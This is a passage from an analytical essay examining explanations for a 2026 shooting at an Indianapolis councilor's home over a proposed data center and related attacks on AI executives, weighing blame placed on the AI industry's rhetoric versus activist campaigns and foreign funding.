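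In the original Fortune article, *From Molotov cocktails to data center shutdowns* (2026), Roytburg noted that it was unclear whether the gunfire of 12 April had a target. The Week's condensed version kept the arrests but left out this uncertainty, as well as OpenAI's denial, which was already public when Roytburg wrote.

Roytburg described Stop AI as a specific radical group that had staged protests and surprise deliveries of subpoenas. The Week's digest called it "the 'Stop AI' movement", driven by young people, and a reader could easily mistake a small organization for everyone who dislikes AI. Roytburg also reported that pundits were variously blaming the attacks on Stop AI, critical journalists, and Altman himself for his apocalyptic rhetoric. The Week kept only the complaint against the industry and ended with Merchant's prediction that the backlash would "get worse from here". None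 of the four in the digest disagrees with another, although a digest ought to be good at showing disagreement. It also includes nothing from the Indianapolis opponents of the data center, who had condemned the shooting on the day it happened.

### Approval online

According to The Week's summary of Duffy, "many people" on social media justified the attacks on Altman, and some activists called Moreno-Gama a hero. They compared him to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024.

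The digest gives no figure for "many". Journalists looking for approval of an attack on a famous billionaire will find it whether a hundred people hold that view or a million. The one comment The Week quotes is a Reddit user's prediction that if the "commoditization of what it means to be human" continues, violence "will be much more common". Plenty of people who deplore violence have predicted the same, so the comment isn't clearly approval.

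Approval still matters, because strangers' applause may encourage someone who is considering an attack. But all the approval The Week cites concerns Altman, and none of it is for the shooting at the home of a city councilor and his eight-year-old.

According to this paragraph, Moreno-Gama had posted about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs". If he wrote the post, his model was a killing that had nothing to do with AI. The firebombing would then fit at least as well in a series of attacks on corporate executives as in one that starts with the shooting at Gibson's home.

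### $64 billion, and newer counts

The Week's digest also reports, without naming a source, that Americans "have stopped or delayed $64 billion worth of data centers in two years". The figure almost certainly comes from Data Center Watch's first report, which gave the same total in 2025, made up of about $18 billion in projects that opponents had blocked and $46 billion in projects they had delayed.

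So less than a third of the money was for projects that had stopped. Such totals count a project's full announced value, whether it is stopped or only delayed by a few months. They also include setbacks that may have had causes other than opposition, and may include speculative projects of the kind Knuhtsen and colleagues described.

By April 2026 the number was also a year old, and readers would naturally have taken "in two years" to mean the previous two years. Newer counts are much higher. Nolan reported that local resistance blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion between April and June 2025 alone. For the first quarter of 2026, Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects worth $130 billion.

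These sums shouldn't be added, because a project delayed in one period can be counted again in the next. The dollar values are also a poor guide to how fast opposition is spreading, because a few enormous campuses can dominate a total. Between the two quarters, the number of projects nearly quadrupled while their total value rose by a third, since the average project fell from about $4.9 billion to about $1.7 billion. Some of the growth may come from better tracking, as more local newspapers cover these disputes.

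The Week's figure was therefore too low for its date, and the magazine understated its own point about lawful resistance. The figure does not measure violence. At $500 million, Metrobloks would have made up less than 1% of the $64 billion.

### The Week's later explainer

The Week returned to the shooting in *Will the data center backlash halt AI's advance?*, an explainer by Joel Mathis. The article is about opposition to data center construction and doesn't mention the Altman attacks. It introduces the shooting by citing Lila Shroff of The Atlantic, who warned that the backlash "could get very ugly". It then cites her statement that developers canceled a "record number of proposed projects" in the first quarter after local pushback, before describing the 13 shots and the note under Gibson's doormat.

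This order makes the cancellations and the shots both look like examples of ugliness, although a canceled project usually means that residents persuaded officials or wore down a developer, which is how planning disputes are supposed to work. If anything, a record number of cancellations is a reason to expect less violence, because opponents can see that they can win without it. "Canceled" is also a narrower category than Data Center Watch's "blocked or delayed", so Shroff's record and the count of 75 projects measure different things.

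Further down, Shroff makes the better argument that people who dislike AI can't stop Anthropic from distributing its Claude model, but "they can raise concerns about new construction at a local city-council meeting". Neither Futurism nor the earlier digest offered this mechanism, in which people angry at distant companies direct their anger at whichever official they can reach. A councilor may end up being held responsible for job losses and deepfakes as well as for a building's height. Astra Taylor and Saul Levin, whom the explainer quotes from The Guardian, welcome this turn to local politics. They see land-use fights as a way to oppose "job-eating algorithms" and "autonomous drone strikes".

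If Shroff is right, local officials face more hostility than their own decisions would provoke, some of it from people who live far from the site. Councilors could then be at risk even where the neighbors are peaceful. Whether this explains the attack on Gibson depends on who fired the shots. The attack would strongly support her argument if the shooter was a stranger with a grudge against AI, but only weakly if the shooter had been involved in the Metrobloks hearings.

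## Substack writers who blamed the AI industry's conduct

Shroff explains how anger at distant companies could reach a local councilor, but not why so many people are angry at those companies. Soon after the attacks, the Substack writers Brian Merchant and Alberto Romero offered explanations that put much of the blame on the AI industry. Both have also drawn on the history of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s.

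### Merchant's four causes

Merchant is a technology journalist whose book *Blood in the Machine* is a sympathetic history of the Luddites. His essay *Why the AI backlash has turned violent* was out by 15 April, when the forum user alyaza shared its opening paragraphs. They describe the firebombing of Altman's house, the gunfire two nights later and the shots at Gibson's door. Merchant wrote that little was known about the Indianapolis shooter's politics or the motives of the pair police arrested over the gunfire after the firebombing.

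He offered a general explanation all the same. A post with the same title on the blog Stop the AI world, I want to get off condenses it into four causes:

1. AI's leaders market their products with promises of mass layoffs.
2. AI companies lobby against any constraint on what they do.
3. Several of the industry's leading figures claim that a superhuman AI will end humanity.
4. People feel that companies are forcing data centers on them.

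Talk of layoffs and extinction frightens people, lobbying makes them doubt that the law will protect them, and a data center gives them a nearby part of the industry to target. An attacker driven by this combination wouldn't need to belong to a movement or to have read anything about AI safety.

Merchant also argued that sympathy for the firebombing went well beyond people who fear extinction. He wrote that others had "hailed" the suspect "as a folk hero for acting on behalf of class interests", in a passage quoted in Aventine's *Welcome to the AI Backlash* (2026). This fits the wider view he and Bateman presented in a July podcast, *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), that AI is the latest round of a centuries-old struggle in which bosses use new technology to weaken workers. Merchant doesn't believe the extinction warnings himself. He wrote in September that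 "AI will not exterminate the human race", though he thought the idea that it could might help the movement against big technology companies (Merchant, 2026, *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*). The third cause on the list is therefore a claim about what people believe, and it can be true even if the belief is false.

### Romero on looms and data centers

Romero writes The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI. He makes two arguments in his essay *AI Will Be Met With Violence, and Nothing Good Will Come of It*.

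The first is about targets. Anyone could break a loom, which was made of wood and string, but a data center is concrete and steel, with fences, guards and a spare for every component. Wrecking the servers would not destroy the AI, because it runs on many chips in many places. Romero allows that someone could bomb a data center, and notes that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had threatened an OpenAI campus in Abu Dhabi. Human bodies are still as fragile as they were two centuries ago, so Romero concludes that angry people will attack other people as the machines get harder to reach. He cites the firebombing, the shots at Gibson's house, and a threat in November 2025 to murder staff at OpenAI's offices.

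Romero's second argument is that anger usually fades before it becomes violence, but will escalate if people feel "they have no place in the future". They might feel this because AI agents have taken their work, their skills are obsolete, or they expect AI to kill everyone. People in that position think they have nothing to lose. Romero blames the companies for building a technology that will disrupt white-collar work without first ensuring a safe transition, and for constantly announcing the disruption. When Altman or Dario Amodei of Anthropic warns him that he could lose his job, his reaction is that "you are doing this".

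Romero thinks AI has become a scapegoat, that most layoffs blamed on it have other causes, and that opponents mix real arguments, such as the theft of data, with "fake ones, like the water stuff". Water use was one of the Indianapolis protesters' objections in Martindale-Brightwood, so he considers part of their case false.

### The killing of William Horsfall

Romero's historical example is William Horsfall, a mill owner whom Luddites shot on Crosland Moor, near Huddersfield, on 28 April 1812. Romero tells the story as a satirical parallel to the attack on Altman, with an expensive car in place of Horsfall's horse.

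Other accounts support most of the details about Horsfall. He employed 400 people at his mill in Marsden and had vowed to "ride up to his saddle in Luddite blood", according to Executed Today's *1813*. An officer reported that the people around the wounded man called him an oppressor of the poor and did not help him. Two details differ, though neither affects the argument. Romero says Horsfall died a day later from a shot to the groin, while Luddite Bicentenary's *30th April 1812* (2012) puts the death 38 hours after the shooting and cites an army surgeon who described wounds to the abdomen and both thighs.

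Romero's choice of machine and his account of a lone gunman matter more. George Mellor, whom he names as the killer, was one of four attackers, according to the Huddersfield Examiner. Benjamin Walker testified against the other three, Mellor, William Thorpe and Thomas Smith, who were hanged at York in January 1813. A court therefore established who was in the group that attacked Horsfall, whereas nobody knows whether the Indianapolis shooter had accomplices.

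The issue was cropping machines, which trimmed the surface of woolen cloth, rather than looms. Horsfall had encouraged other mill owners in Marsden to install them. Mellor, who shot him, was a cloth-dresser from the same district, and the machines threatened his trade. *William Horsfall's last journey, 28 April 1812* (2012) places Mellor at John Wood's cropping shop beside the canal at Longroyd Bridge. Luddites elsewhere did break looms, but the famous image of Luddites smashing a machine is misleading. Hargreaves (2012) showed in *Yorkshire Luddism* that it cannot date from 1812, because the machine is a Jacquard loom, which Britain did not yet use.

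Romero could have chosen a better example from the same month. William Cartwright had fortified his mill at Rawfolds, and when armed Luddites attacked it, the defenders drove them off and wounded several. All Things Brougham says that after this defeat some Luddites turned their attention from the machines to the men who installed and defended them. Horsfall was outspoken, and everyone knew that he rode home from market on Tuesdays. An attack on an exposed person after a failed attack on a defended building fits Romero's mechanism almost exactly, but this happened in 1812, with machines he describes as easy to break. If Rawfolds is a guide, armed guards can lead attackers to target people instead, whether the building contains cropping machines or servers.

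### "This isn't the Luddites' era"

Many other writers made the comparison, often with less sympathy. A Washington Post editorial on the Indianapolis shooting referred to "deranged Luddites", and National Review's *The Rising Tide of Anti-AI Violence* quotes it with approval. The Post used the Luddites as an example of irrational violence, whereas Merchant's history presents them as workers with good reasons. We would need to know something about the Indianapolis shooter to apply either description.

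The historical Luddites tried legal means first. Wakefield Historical Society's *The Luddite Risings of 1812* recounts that Yorkshire's shearmen, whose trade the cropping machines threatened, spent years gathering petitions with tens of thousands of names and raising money to sponsor legislation before Parliament's inquiry went against them. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that some turned to machine-breaking only after repeated failure, though it cautions that the parallel with AI is "not exact".

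This is the best historical support for the escalation claim, but it matches Indianapolis poorly. Indianapolis residents had lost one vote, and the elected council had yet to decide. Residents could also vote Gibson out, while most textile workers in 1812 had no vote at all. The Luddites also claimed to act for a collective, whereas whoever wrote "No Data Centers" didn't claim to speak for anyone. Michigan Public's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* (2026) describes an 1812 declaration signed "by order of King Ludd", a leader invented because a mysterious commander seemed more threatening. Even with the Luddites' letters and trials to work from, a historian in a University of Cambridge (2012) article still asked "exactly whose views they represented".

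Will Rinehart rejected the comparison to the Luddites in *A violent reaction to AI is bubbling*, an op-ed that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, carried on 22 April. He agreed that "a dark form of anti-technology politics" was taking shape, citing the firebombing, the shots at Gibson's home and crowds attacking driverless taxis. But he focused on the attackers' choices, writing that some people don't merely resist the future but try to "terrorize the people and institutions embracing it".

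That explanation has an advantage over both Substack accounts in the Indianapolis case because it needs no theory about jobs or extinction. Shots at an official's front door, with a demand left on the doorstep, look like intimidation whatever the grievance was. But Rinehart still assumes that the shooter was resisting "the future". Gibson had supported one building on the site of an old drive-in, and a neighbor could hate that plan without objecting to technology.

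In *Blood in the datacenter*, which starts from the Indianapolis shooting, the software engineer Sean Goedecke gives a more practical reason for thinking the Luddites a poor model. According to daily.dev's summary, he argues that Luddism wouldn't work today. The Luddites organized in local cells against local machines, but a data center anywhere can replace jobs everywhere, so stopping one protects nobody's job. He recommends voting and legislation instead.

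Goedecke meant his point as advice, but it also bears on the motive for the shooting. Frightening an Indianapolis councilor would achieve almost nothing for someone worried about losing a job to AI. That is only weak evidence of a local motive, because whoever shot at the house may not have thought through what it would achieve.

### A councilor and an empty lot

Romero's argument about targets doesn't fit the Indianapolis shooting, because the data center proposed for 25th Street and Sherman Drive hadn't been built. Guards and fences can't have driven the shooter to target Gibson instead of the building. Gibson more likely became a target because the decision was still open and he had influence over it.

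Data centers also aren't as unreachable as Romero suggests. They depend on power lines and substations outside the fence, so people who want to damage infrastructure still have options that don't involve shooting at anyone. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, saboteurs, allegedly an anarchist cell, damaged electrical facilities near Bourges in France on the night of the Indianapolis shooting and cut power to nearby arms factories.

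His second argument can't be tested here yet, because nobody knows whether the shooter had lost a job, feared losing one, or felt shut out of the future.

Merchant's four causes fit the dispute unevenly:

- *Layoffs.* Residents complained that the project would create few lasting jobs, which is different from fearing that AI would take theirs. Jasmine Sun, whose newsletter post is jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), noted that Gibson's promise of 300 jobs did not calm the booing. That suggests the crowd didn't believe him or didn't think the jobs were worth it.
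- *Lobbying.* The nearest local equivalent is that Metrobloks pressed on after six councilors asked it to wait. That could well have angered people, but Metrobloks is a small developer, and its request for a rezoning had nothing to do with the industry's campaigns against AI laws.
- *Extinction.* Nothing in the note or in the residents' published objections mentions it.
- *Imposed data centers.* This fits well, since the commission approved the project over the objections of most people who took part.

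The cause that fits is also the least specific to AI, since people make the same complaint about highways, landfills and prisons. The scholar Mauro Lubrano, as described by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, sorts anti-technology grievances into three kinds: material ones such as lost jobs and inequality, ontological ones about losing meaning or human identity, and existential ones about threats to humanity, nature or civilization. Complaints about lead in the soil and a 70-foot building beside a grocery store don't fit easily into any of these categories. An August column in Newsday comes closer, listing a lost "sense of agency" among the reasons economic revolutions cause resentment.

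Merchant wrote that Gibson "had just voted to approve" the data center, and Sun wrote that he had "recently approved" it. Gibson had done neither, but he had spoken for the rezoning, as Naughton (2026) correctly wrote in *Tech bros, beware*. The error matters more in Merchant's essay than in a news story, because a vote would make Gibson the official who imposed the project. This makes the shooting seem to fit Merchant's argument better than it does.

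Merchant could drop Indianapolis and still explain why people dislike AI, but his title presents the piece as an explanation of violence. Without Indianapolis, his remaining examples are the gunfire of 12 April, which probably had nothing to do with Altman, and a firebombing whose suspect wrote mainly about extinction. Only one of the four causes has a clear link to a known attack. The other three might still explain why some people applauded the attack, and Merchant's argument is stronger on that point.

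Compact, a political magazine, revisited the philosopher Hannah Arendt's argument that power comes from people acting together, and that people turn to violence when they can't do so. The Indianapolis opponents had letters, a coalition and six councilors on their side. On Arendt's view, they had less reason for violence than someone with no group to join.

### Who raised the temperature

On the day of the firebombing, Altman published a blog post asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, replied in *Sam Altman's second thoughts* that AI executives had been escalating the rhetoric for years. In 2014 Elon Musk said "we are summoning the demon". Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind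 signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Newton also contrasted Altman's appeal to democracy with OpenAI's record. The company had lobbied against a California safety bill and for a weaker AI Act in the European Union, and it had backed an Illinois bill to limit its liability for serious harm. It also sent a sheriff to serve a subpoena at the home of a nonprofit advocate for another California bill. Newton argued that people who think they can control AI companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn to violence, so fighting those laws makes the public angrier. He disclosed a possible conflict of interest, since his fiancé works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, but the lobbying and the quotations are on the public record.

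His argument applies better to state and national AI laws than to Martindale-Brightwood, where the available process was a zoning hearing that no AI company had blocked. He mentions the Indianapolis shooting only briefly and describes Gibson's role accurately. But he writes that the "perpetrators" of the week's attacks seemed too disturbed to see that violence wouldn't stop AI, although nobody knew anything about the Indianapolis shooter.

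Sun likewise called a backlash the "inevitable consequence" of persuading the country that very powerful AI was coming. By July, Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, was reporting a similar view among specialists, that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can create desperation. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, made the same kind of causal claim from the industry's side. Fortune reported him saying that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". If that is true of critics' warnings, which might push someone toward violence, it also applies to warnings from chief executives.

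Frightening statements could plausibly contribute to violence, but they can't be the whole cause, because they go back more than a decade and the attacks came in 2026. Newton would answer that the public now believes the warnings because the technology has begun to match the predictions. That may be right, but then the technology's progress is also much of the cause.

The same statements also reached everyone who protested peacefully. *The Data Center Backlash Is a Rare Bright Spot in American Politics* (Ford, 2026) blamed the industry for marketing its products as harmful to ordinary people, much as Merchant had, but used this to explain a political movement that Ford welcomed. The statements can't by themselves explain the shooting, since they led thousands of people to sign petitions and only one to open fire.

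Better evidence would come from the attackers themselves. In Indianapolis, an arrest might produce messages, searches or a confession showing that the shooter had followed what AI executives said and took it as a reason to act. If the shooter's phone contained only zoning notices and complaints about Gibson, the theory would fail in this case. Even the firebombing is ambiguous, because the suspect accused Altman and other technology leaders of gambling with humanity's future but also read Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the companies who, like their executives, warns of extinction. To show that the industry's words mattered, investigators would have to separate their effect from that of very similar words by its opponents.

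Researchers could also check across cases whether threats rise after prominent forecasts of job losses, and whether officials who support data centers receive more threats than officials who support equally unpopular warehouses or power plants. If the rates were about the same, the anger would probably have more to do with land use than with AI. Changes in how companies behave are weaker evidence. In July, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reported that threats had executives reconsidering how they talk about their products. That shows what executives fear, but they could be wrong about what provokes people.

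Even if the evidence showed that warnings contribute to violence, it wouldn't follow that executives should stop giving them. If AI is likely to eliminate many jobs, workers are better off knowing, and a company that expected mass layoffs and said nothing would deserve more blame. Romero conflates two complaints, one about building the technology before anyone has prepared for its effects and another about talking so much about it. The first is much stronger. Newton saw the difficulty and wrote that he struggled to understand what de-escalating the rhetoric would even mean.

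### Explaining and excusing

A writer can explain what caused an attack without arguing that the attacker deserves less blame or that the attack was right. Newton made this distinction clearly, writing that pointing out Altman's own warnings was "in no way to suggest that he deserved to be attacked".

Romero is just as explicit that the violence "must be condemned" and that nothing Altman could say would justify it. But his argument sometimes weakens that condemnation. In his worst case, where people feel they have nothing to lose, the choice becomes "die or kill". Someone who really had only those options would have a strong excuse, but the shooter, who fired at a councilor's door over a rezoning, could have gone to the next council meeting. Romero's satire also weakens the condemnation by casting Altman as a modern Horsfall, a boastful oppressor who deserved to be attacked.

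One reader may have gone further than Merchant intended. Under alyaza's copy of Merchant's opening, this commenter listed the harms that AI companies were doing and added, "No surprise people want them dead". The remark can be read as a prediction or as approval.

Officials who want to prevent another shooting need to know what led to the first, so it would be a mistake for writers to put off looking for causes, as some critics would prefer. The Lowy Institute advises condemning violence while engaging with legitimate grievances, and keeping the two separate. For Indianapolis, that means dealing with the neighborhood's complaints about lead and electric bills because they have merit, as they did on 5 April, before anyone fired at Gibson's house.

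## Writers who blamed the campaign against data centers

Several conservative and pro-industry writers blamed the shooting on the people who organize against data centers. In *The Bullets at the Door*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer amuse called it the "predictable end-state" of a movement whose rhetoric had escalated for eighteen months. amuse wrote that the campaign's organizers "have now produced 13 bullets in a councilman's front door".

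amuse named no Indianapolis group and wrongly said that Gibson had voted for the rezoning. The local details came from the conservative news site in The Daily Wire's *Anti-Data Center Campaign Targeted Lawmaker Whose House Was Shot Up*. Put together, the argument runs:

1. Activist groups named Gibson and organized people to put pressure on him.
2. The national organizations behind those groups had received millions of dollars from foreign donors.
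3. Campaigns like this one raise the risk that somebody will intimidate or attack the official.

### What the campaign asked people to do

The Daily Wire's main evidence was a set of posts by the central Indiana chapter of Indivisible, a national progressive network. Indivisible's event page asked for volunteers to "help pressure your city-county councilor". Volunteers would phone residents of Martindale-Brightwood, tell them a data center might be coming, and connect them with their councilor so they could object. A dialing system would supply scripts. Matt Davis of LiveFree Indiana, a partner group, was helping to run the calls.

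The harshest line on the page is that Gibson was "committed to delivering on behalf of the developer" although the project had no support. The claim about support was false, since the planning commission had received two letters in favor, one of them from Gibson. The rest of the line implies that Gibson put a company ahead of constituents, which may be unfair but is a common criticism of politicians. People said worse to Gibson's face on 1 April, when some of the crowd shouted "Lies" and others hurled insults after the vote, The Spokesman-Review reported.

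The Sierra Club, the other national group that the Daily Wire named, asked for even less. In its Indianapolis-area group's newsletter, *January 2026 update from your local Heartlands Group*, Dien-Johns (2026) told members to attend the rezoning hearing on 15 January and warned them it could be long. The item on Metrobloks didn't mention Gibson.

The Daily Wire quoted no threat or home address from the posts, though it had good reason to if it had found one. It wrote that Gibson had announced his support "just days" before the shooting, but his letter to the commission dates from January. It also got his first name wrong throughout.

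The phone bank also revealed nothing secret. *Stop the Metrobloks Data Center in Martindale-Brightwood*, a petition by local minister Robert C, named Gibson as a supporter of the plan, and anyone at the hearing on 1 April could hear him speak for it. But a phone bank can reach people who would otherwise have paid no attention, and make some of them angry. That is the best argument for the third step, though nothing published shows that the shooter made or received one of these calls, or saw Indivisible's posts.

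### Where the $39 million went

The figures on foreign money come from a report by the American Energy Institute, which is unrelated to the American Enterprise Institute. According to The Center Square, the report used tax filings, annual reports and grant databases to identify 12 organizations that oppose data centers and had together received more than $39 million from foreign donors.

The Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show* gives a breakdown by donor. All the recipients it lists had signed a letter to Congress in December 2025 calling for a national moratorium. Its individual figures add up to about $39.3 million:

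| Donor | Recipients | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oak Foundation | 350.org, GAIA, Oil Change International, New York Communities for Change | $18.4 million |
| Hansjörg Wyss | Indivisible, Americans for Financial Reform, Sierra Club, Greenpeace USA | $14.0 million |
| KR Foundation | 350.org, Friends of the Earth, Oil Change International | about $3.5 million |
| Quadrature Climate Foundation | 350.org, John Muir Project | about $3.2 million |
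| Chris Hohn | Extinction Rebellion | $0.2 million |

The $39 million is the total these donors gave to the organizations, most of which work on many other issues, and nobody has shown that the organizations spent that sum on the campaign against data centers. A spokeswoman for Wyss's foundation told the Free Beacon that the foundation had nothing to do with the letter and that its grants were "unrelated". A donor would say this whether or not it was true, but nobody has produced a grant agreement that contradicts her.

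Only two of the recipients, Indivisible and the Sierra Club, appear in the accusations about Indianapolis, and they account for about $9.6 million. Much of that may come from older grants. *Follow the Money*, a companion piece by amuse, put the Wyss Foundation's 2024 grants to the Sierra Club Foundation at $150,000, compared with $2.1 million for the Sierra Club in the table's underlying figures. The report found foreign money at roughly one in twenty of the more than 230 organizations that signed the letter.

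The Daily Wire's *Left-Wing Foreign Billionaires Fund Groups Trying To Cripple AI Infrastructure*, apparently published in the week before the shooting, claimed that the money reached Martindale-Brightwood. It said national organizations "farm out funding" to local affiliates such as "Stop The Data Center Coming To Martindale Brightwood", but gave no amount, date or statement from a recipient. That name closely resembles the wording of Indivisible's event page, so The Daily Wire may have mistaken a phone bank for an organization.

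A canceled check would show only that somebody had paid for calls to residents. To connect the donors to the shooting, investigators would also need evidence that the campaign had influenced the shooter.

### The American Energy Institute's own interests

Jason Isaac, a former Texas state representative, founded the institute in 2015 as the Texas Natural Gas Foundation, according to DeSmog's *American Energy Institute (AEI)*. DeSmog investigates opponents of climate policy, so it isn't neutral either, but it cites corporate records and tax filings. The institute has a sister trade association whose members are mostly fossil fuel companies. Although it warns of "dark money," the institute took $725,000 in 2023 and 2024 from DonorsTrust, a fund that lets donors stay anonymous.

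Gas producers have a stake in the outcome too. The Sierra Club's January newsletter said that the local utility, AES Indiana, had pledged to add more than 700 megawatts of gas power for data centers. These interests are a reason to be wary of what Isaac infers from the grant figures. The figures themselves may still be right, and anyone can check them against the filings.

Isaac told the Daily Wire that when groups name officials and script pressure campaigns, "it raises serious concerns about escalation and the potential for intimidation". He wanted the Justice Department to look for signs of coordination. Ten days after the shooting, he went further in the Washington Examiner's *Foreign cash is sabotaging America in AI race against China* (2026), writing that Indivisible's chapter had singled out Gibson by name and that "Gibson was subsequently the target of violence." This argument rests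 entirely on the order of events. The shooting also came after the commission's vote, Gibson's speech to a booing crowd and his promise not to call the project down, all of which were closer to it in time.

### Coordination and alarm

amuse's wider case is that the opposition is too well organized to be genuine. The evidence includes a count of 188 activist groups in 24 states, talking points that recur from Virginia to Detroit, and a gap of only 107 days between the December letter and the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. National groups certainly do coordinate, and they helped in Indianapolis. A Sierra Club organizer spoke at a press conference there in November 2025, alongside neighborhood leaders. But similar buildings give people similar complaints, and 188 groups could just as well be 188 sets of neighbors. *Follow the Money* even concedes that coordination and wealthy donors are normal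 in civil society, "up to a point". What makes this case different, amuse argues, is that the money is foreign and the target is strategically important. Those are reasons to worry about a moratorium, and they have no bearing on who shot at Gibson's house.

amuse also makes a concession about electricity that hurts the argument. On PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States, the price that suppliers receive for promising to have power available rose more than elevenfold in two years, and the grid's independent monitor attributes a meaningful share of that to data centers. amuse puts more of the blame on slow approvals and the closing of power plants. Indianapolis is on a different grid. Still, if data centers are part of the reason for rising costs somewhere, people can worry about their bills without a foundation paying them to.

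Nathan Leamer, who runs the pro-AI advocacy group Build American AI, blamed the campaign's rhetoric more than its funding. In his Daily Wire opinion piece, *A.I. Doomers Turn Murderous*, he called the shooting "a predictable outcome of escalated alarmism". He argued that if activists say for years that AI will be a catastrophe and that data centers destroy communities, some people will act as if they believe it. Newton made the same argument about AI executives, and Leamer's version fits the Metrobloks dispute no better. As an example of funding from a rich donor, Leamer cited a cryptocurrency gift of more than $660 million to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk from AI, but he did not connect the institute to Martindale-Brightwood.

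Leamer recalled that he and other Federal Communications Commission staff received death threats during the fight over net neutrality, the rules on how internet providers treat traffic. He meant this as a parallel example of overheated language. It also suggests that officials get threats whenever a dispute is bitter enough, whether or not it involves AI. Leamer wrote that the debate belonged in a public hearing, which is where the Sierra Club had sent its members.

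The Washington Post's opinion section also drew a conclusion about the whole movement, under the headline "The anti-data center movement is growing — and becoming more unhinged", which AIDC Pulse (2026), a newsletter on data centers, listed on 9 April. Polls show that the movement is growing, but one shooting can't establish that it is becoming more unhinged. The Post was already hostile to the cause. The New Republic's *Data Centers Are the Enemy We’ve All Been Waiting For* notes that the paper had called a national moratorium Sanders's "Worst Idea Yet". The Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, founded Amazon, one of the largest builders of data centers.

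### Replies from the right and from the accused

The most awkward reply for amuse and the Daily Wire came from another conservative, Daniel Horowitz. His May article, *Data Center Fight Reaching a Boiling Point*, called the opposition "the most localized, organic grassroots movement we've seen in years" and compared it to a bipartisan Tea Party. He blamed claims to the contrary on "Big Tech PR hatchet men". Horowitz did not discuss the shooting, so he answered only the claim about money, not the one about violence.

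His best evidence is a Trump-leaning part of Michigan where people of all kinds had united against data centers. Probably few of them take instructions from Indivisible. But he was careless with numbers. He claimed in a heading that over 90% of a Utah county opposed a huge project, but his figures came from emails to county commissioners, whose senders are not a representative sample of the county. Of those emails, 68% were opposed and 30% only raised concerns or questions.

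The scale of the opposition supports Horowitz. The Washington Examiner's *The data center doomers must be defeated* (2026) described the movement as "Led by socialist Democrats and foreign billionaires", then cited Gallup's finding that seven in ten Americans oppose a data center nearby. It seems unlikely that $39 million spread over many causes could produce such broad opposition.

Calling the opposition in Indianapolis "organic" needs some qualification, because the neighborhood had professional help. Mirror Indy reported that the environmental justice director of the Hoosier Environmental Council was advising the Protect Martindale-Brightwood coalition. This looks like local people recruiting allies. The Sierra Club's Indiana chapter also tells its members to follow and support the coalition, which condemned the shooting the day it happened.

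Neither Indivisible nor the Sierra Club appears to have publicly answered the suggestion that its campaign led to the shooting. The Free Beacon said the groups it named did not respond to its questions about funding. In Wyoming, a local development official had taken up the theory that foreign money was funding the opposition. Jean (2026), in *Some Claim Foreign 'Dark Money' Is Funding Anti-Data Center Sentiment Across U.S*, quoted the reply of Heather Madrid, a resident collecting signatures for a moratorium: "We're being treated like we're stupid". Even the officials and activists there who suspected foreign money accepted that many opponents were sincere.

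A later version of the theory replaced European philanthropists with China. Power The Future, an advocacy group, said in *House Republicans Launch Probe After PTF Exposes Foreign Anti-Data Center Campaigns* that House Republicans had cited its report and asked the FBI to investigate. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reported that independent researchers had found little to support the theory by June. Several of the accused groups denied taking Chinese money. OpenAI flagged some accounts that were posting against data centers, but WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*, in the University of Georgia's copy, quotes the company as finding "no evidence of meaningful breakout" of their messages.

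The Spectator published a more plausible account by a writer who also blames talk of AI doom. The writer thought the Indianapolis shooter shared almost nothing with other attackers except hostility to technology companies, and concluded, "It is a mood, and moods are harder to police than organizations." If that is right, cutting off Wyss's grants would not protect other councilors.

### Naming an official, pressing an official and inciting violence

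A councilor's position on a rezoning is public business, and voters need to know it to hold the councilor to account. Asking people to call or write about it goes further but is still ordinary. In an earlier appeal to data center opponents, Julie Goldsberry of the Greater Troy Neighborhood Association listed contact details for councilors, including Gibson, and asked for emails that were "short, sweet and to the point". Indivisible's phone bank was the same kind of activity, though better equipped.

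The legal definition of incitement is much narrower. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a 1969 Supreme Court decision, the government can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Nothing in the published posts about Gibson advocates breaking the law. The document that prosecutors attribute to Moreno-Gama, which allegedly includes a call to kill, comes far closer to meeting that test.

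The Court has also decided a case similar to the one Isaac describes, *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). Organizers of a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi had published the names of Black residents who kept shopping at the stores, and people fired shots into some homes. The justices held that the organizers were not liable for the violence merely because they had run the boycott or belonged to the same group as those who committed it. Liability required proof that they had authorized, directed or ratified the violence, or had specifically intended to further unlawful aims.

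A lawful campaign can still be reckless. Publishing an official's home address, for example, helps a stranger find the official's family and adds little when people can call the official's office. Organizers can also avoid saying that an official has been bought when they only know that the official disagrees with them. Indivisible's line about the developer came close to that, and a more careful group would have left it out.

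But if this line made Indivisible partly responsible for the 13 bullets, the same standard has to apply to amuse, who named Wyss, George Soros and the head of Food & Water Watch as people behind a campaign that would "produce more" bullets unless somebody stopped it. Someone sent a pipe bomb to Soros's home in 2018. If a stranger attacked one of the three now, amuse would presumably say, correctly, that criticizing powerful people in print is not the same as asking someone to shoot them.

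## Whether other threats and attacks show a trend

Nobody knows why the Indianapolis shooter fired, so the claim that AI backlash is turning violent depends heavily on what has happened elsewhere. If people in many places had attacked officials over data centers, or if threats had grown faster than the disputes, the shooting would look like part of a trend regardless of who fired the shots. Cases reported up to July 2026 include many threats, but apparently no other shooting at an official's home over a data center.

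### Before April 2026

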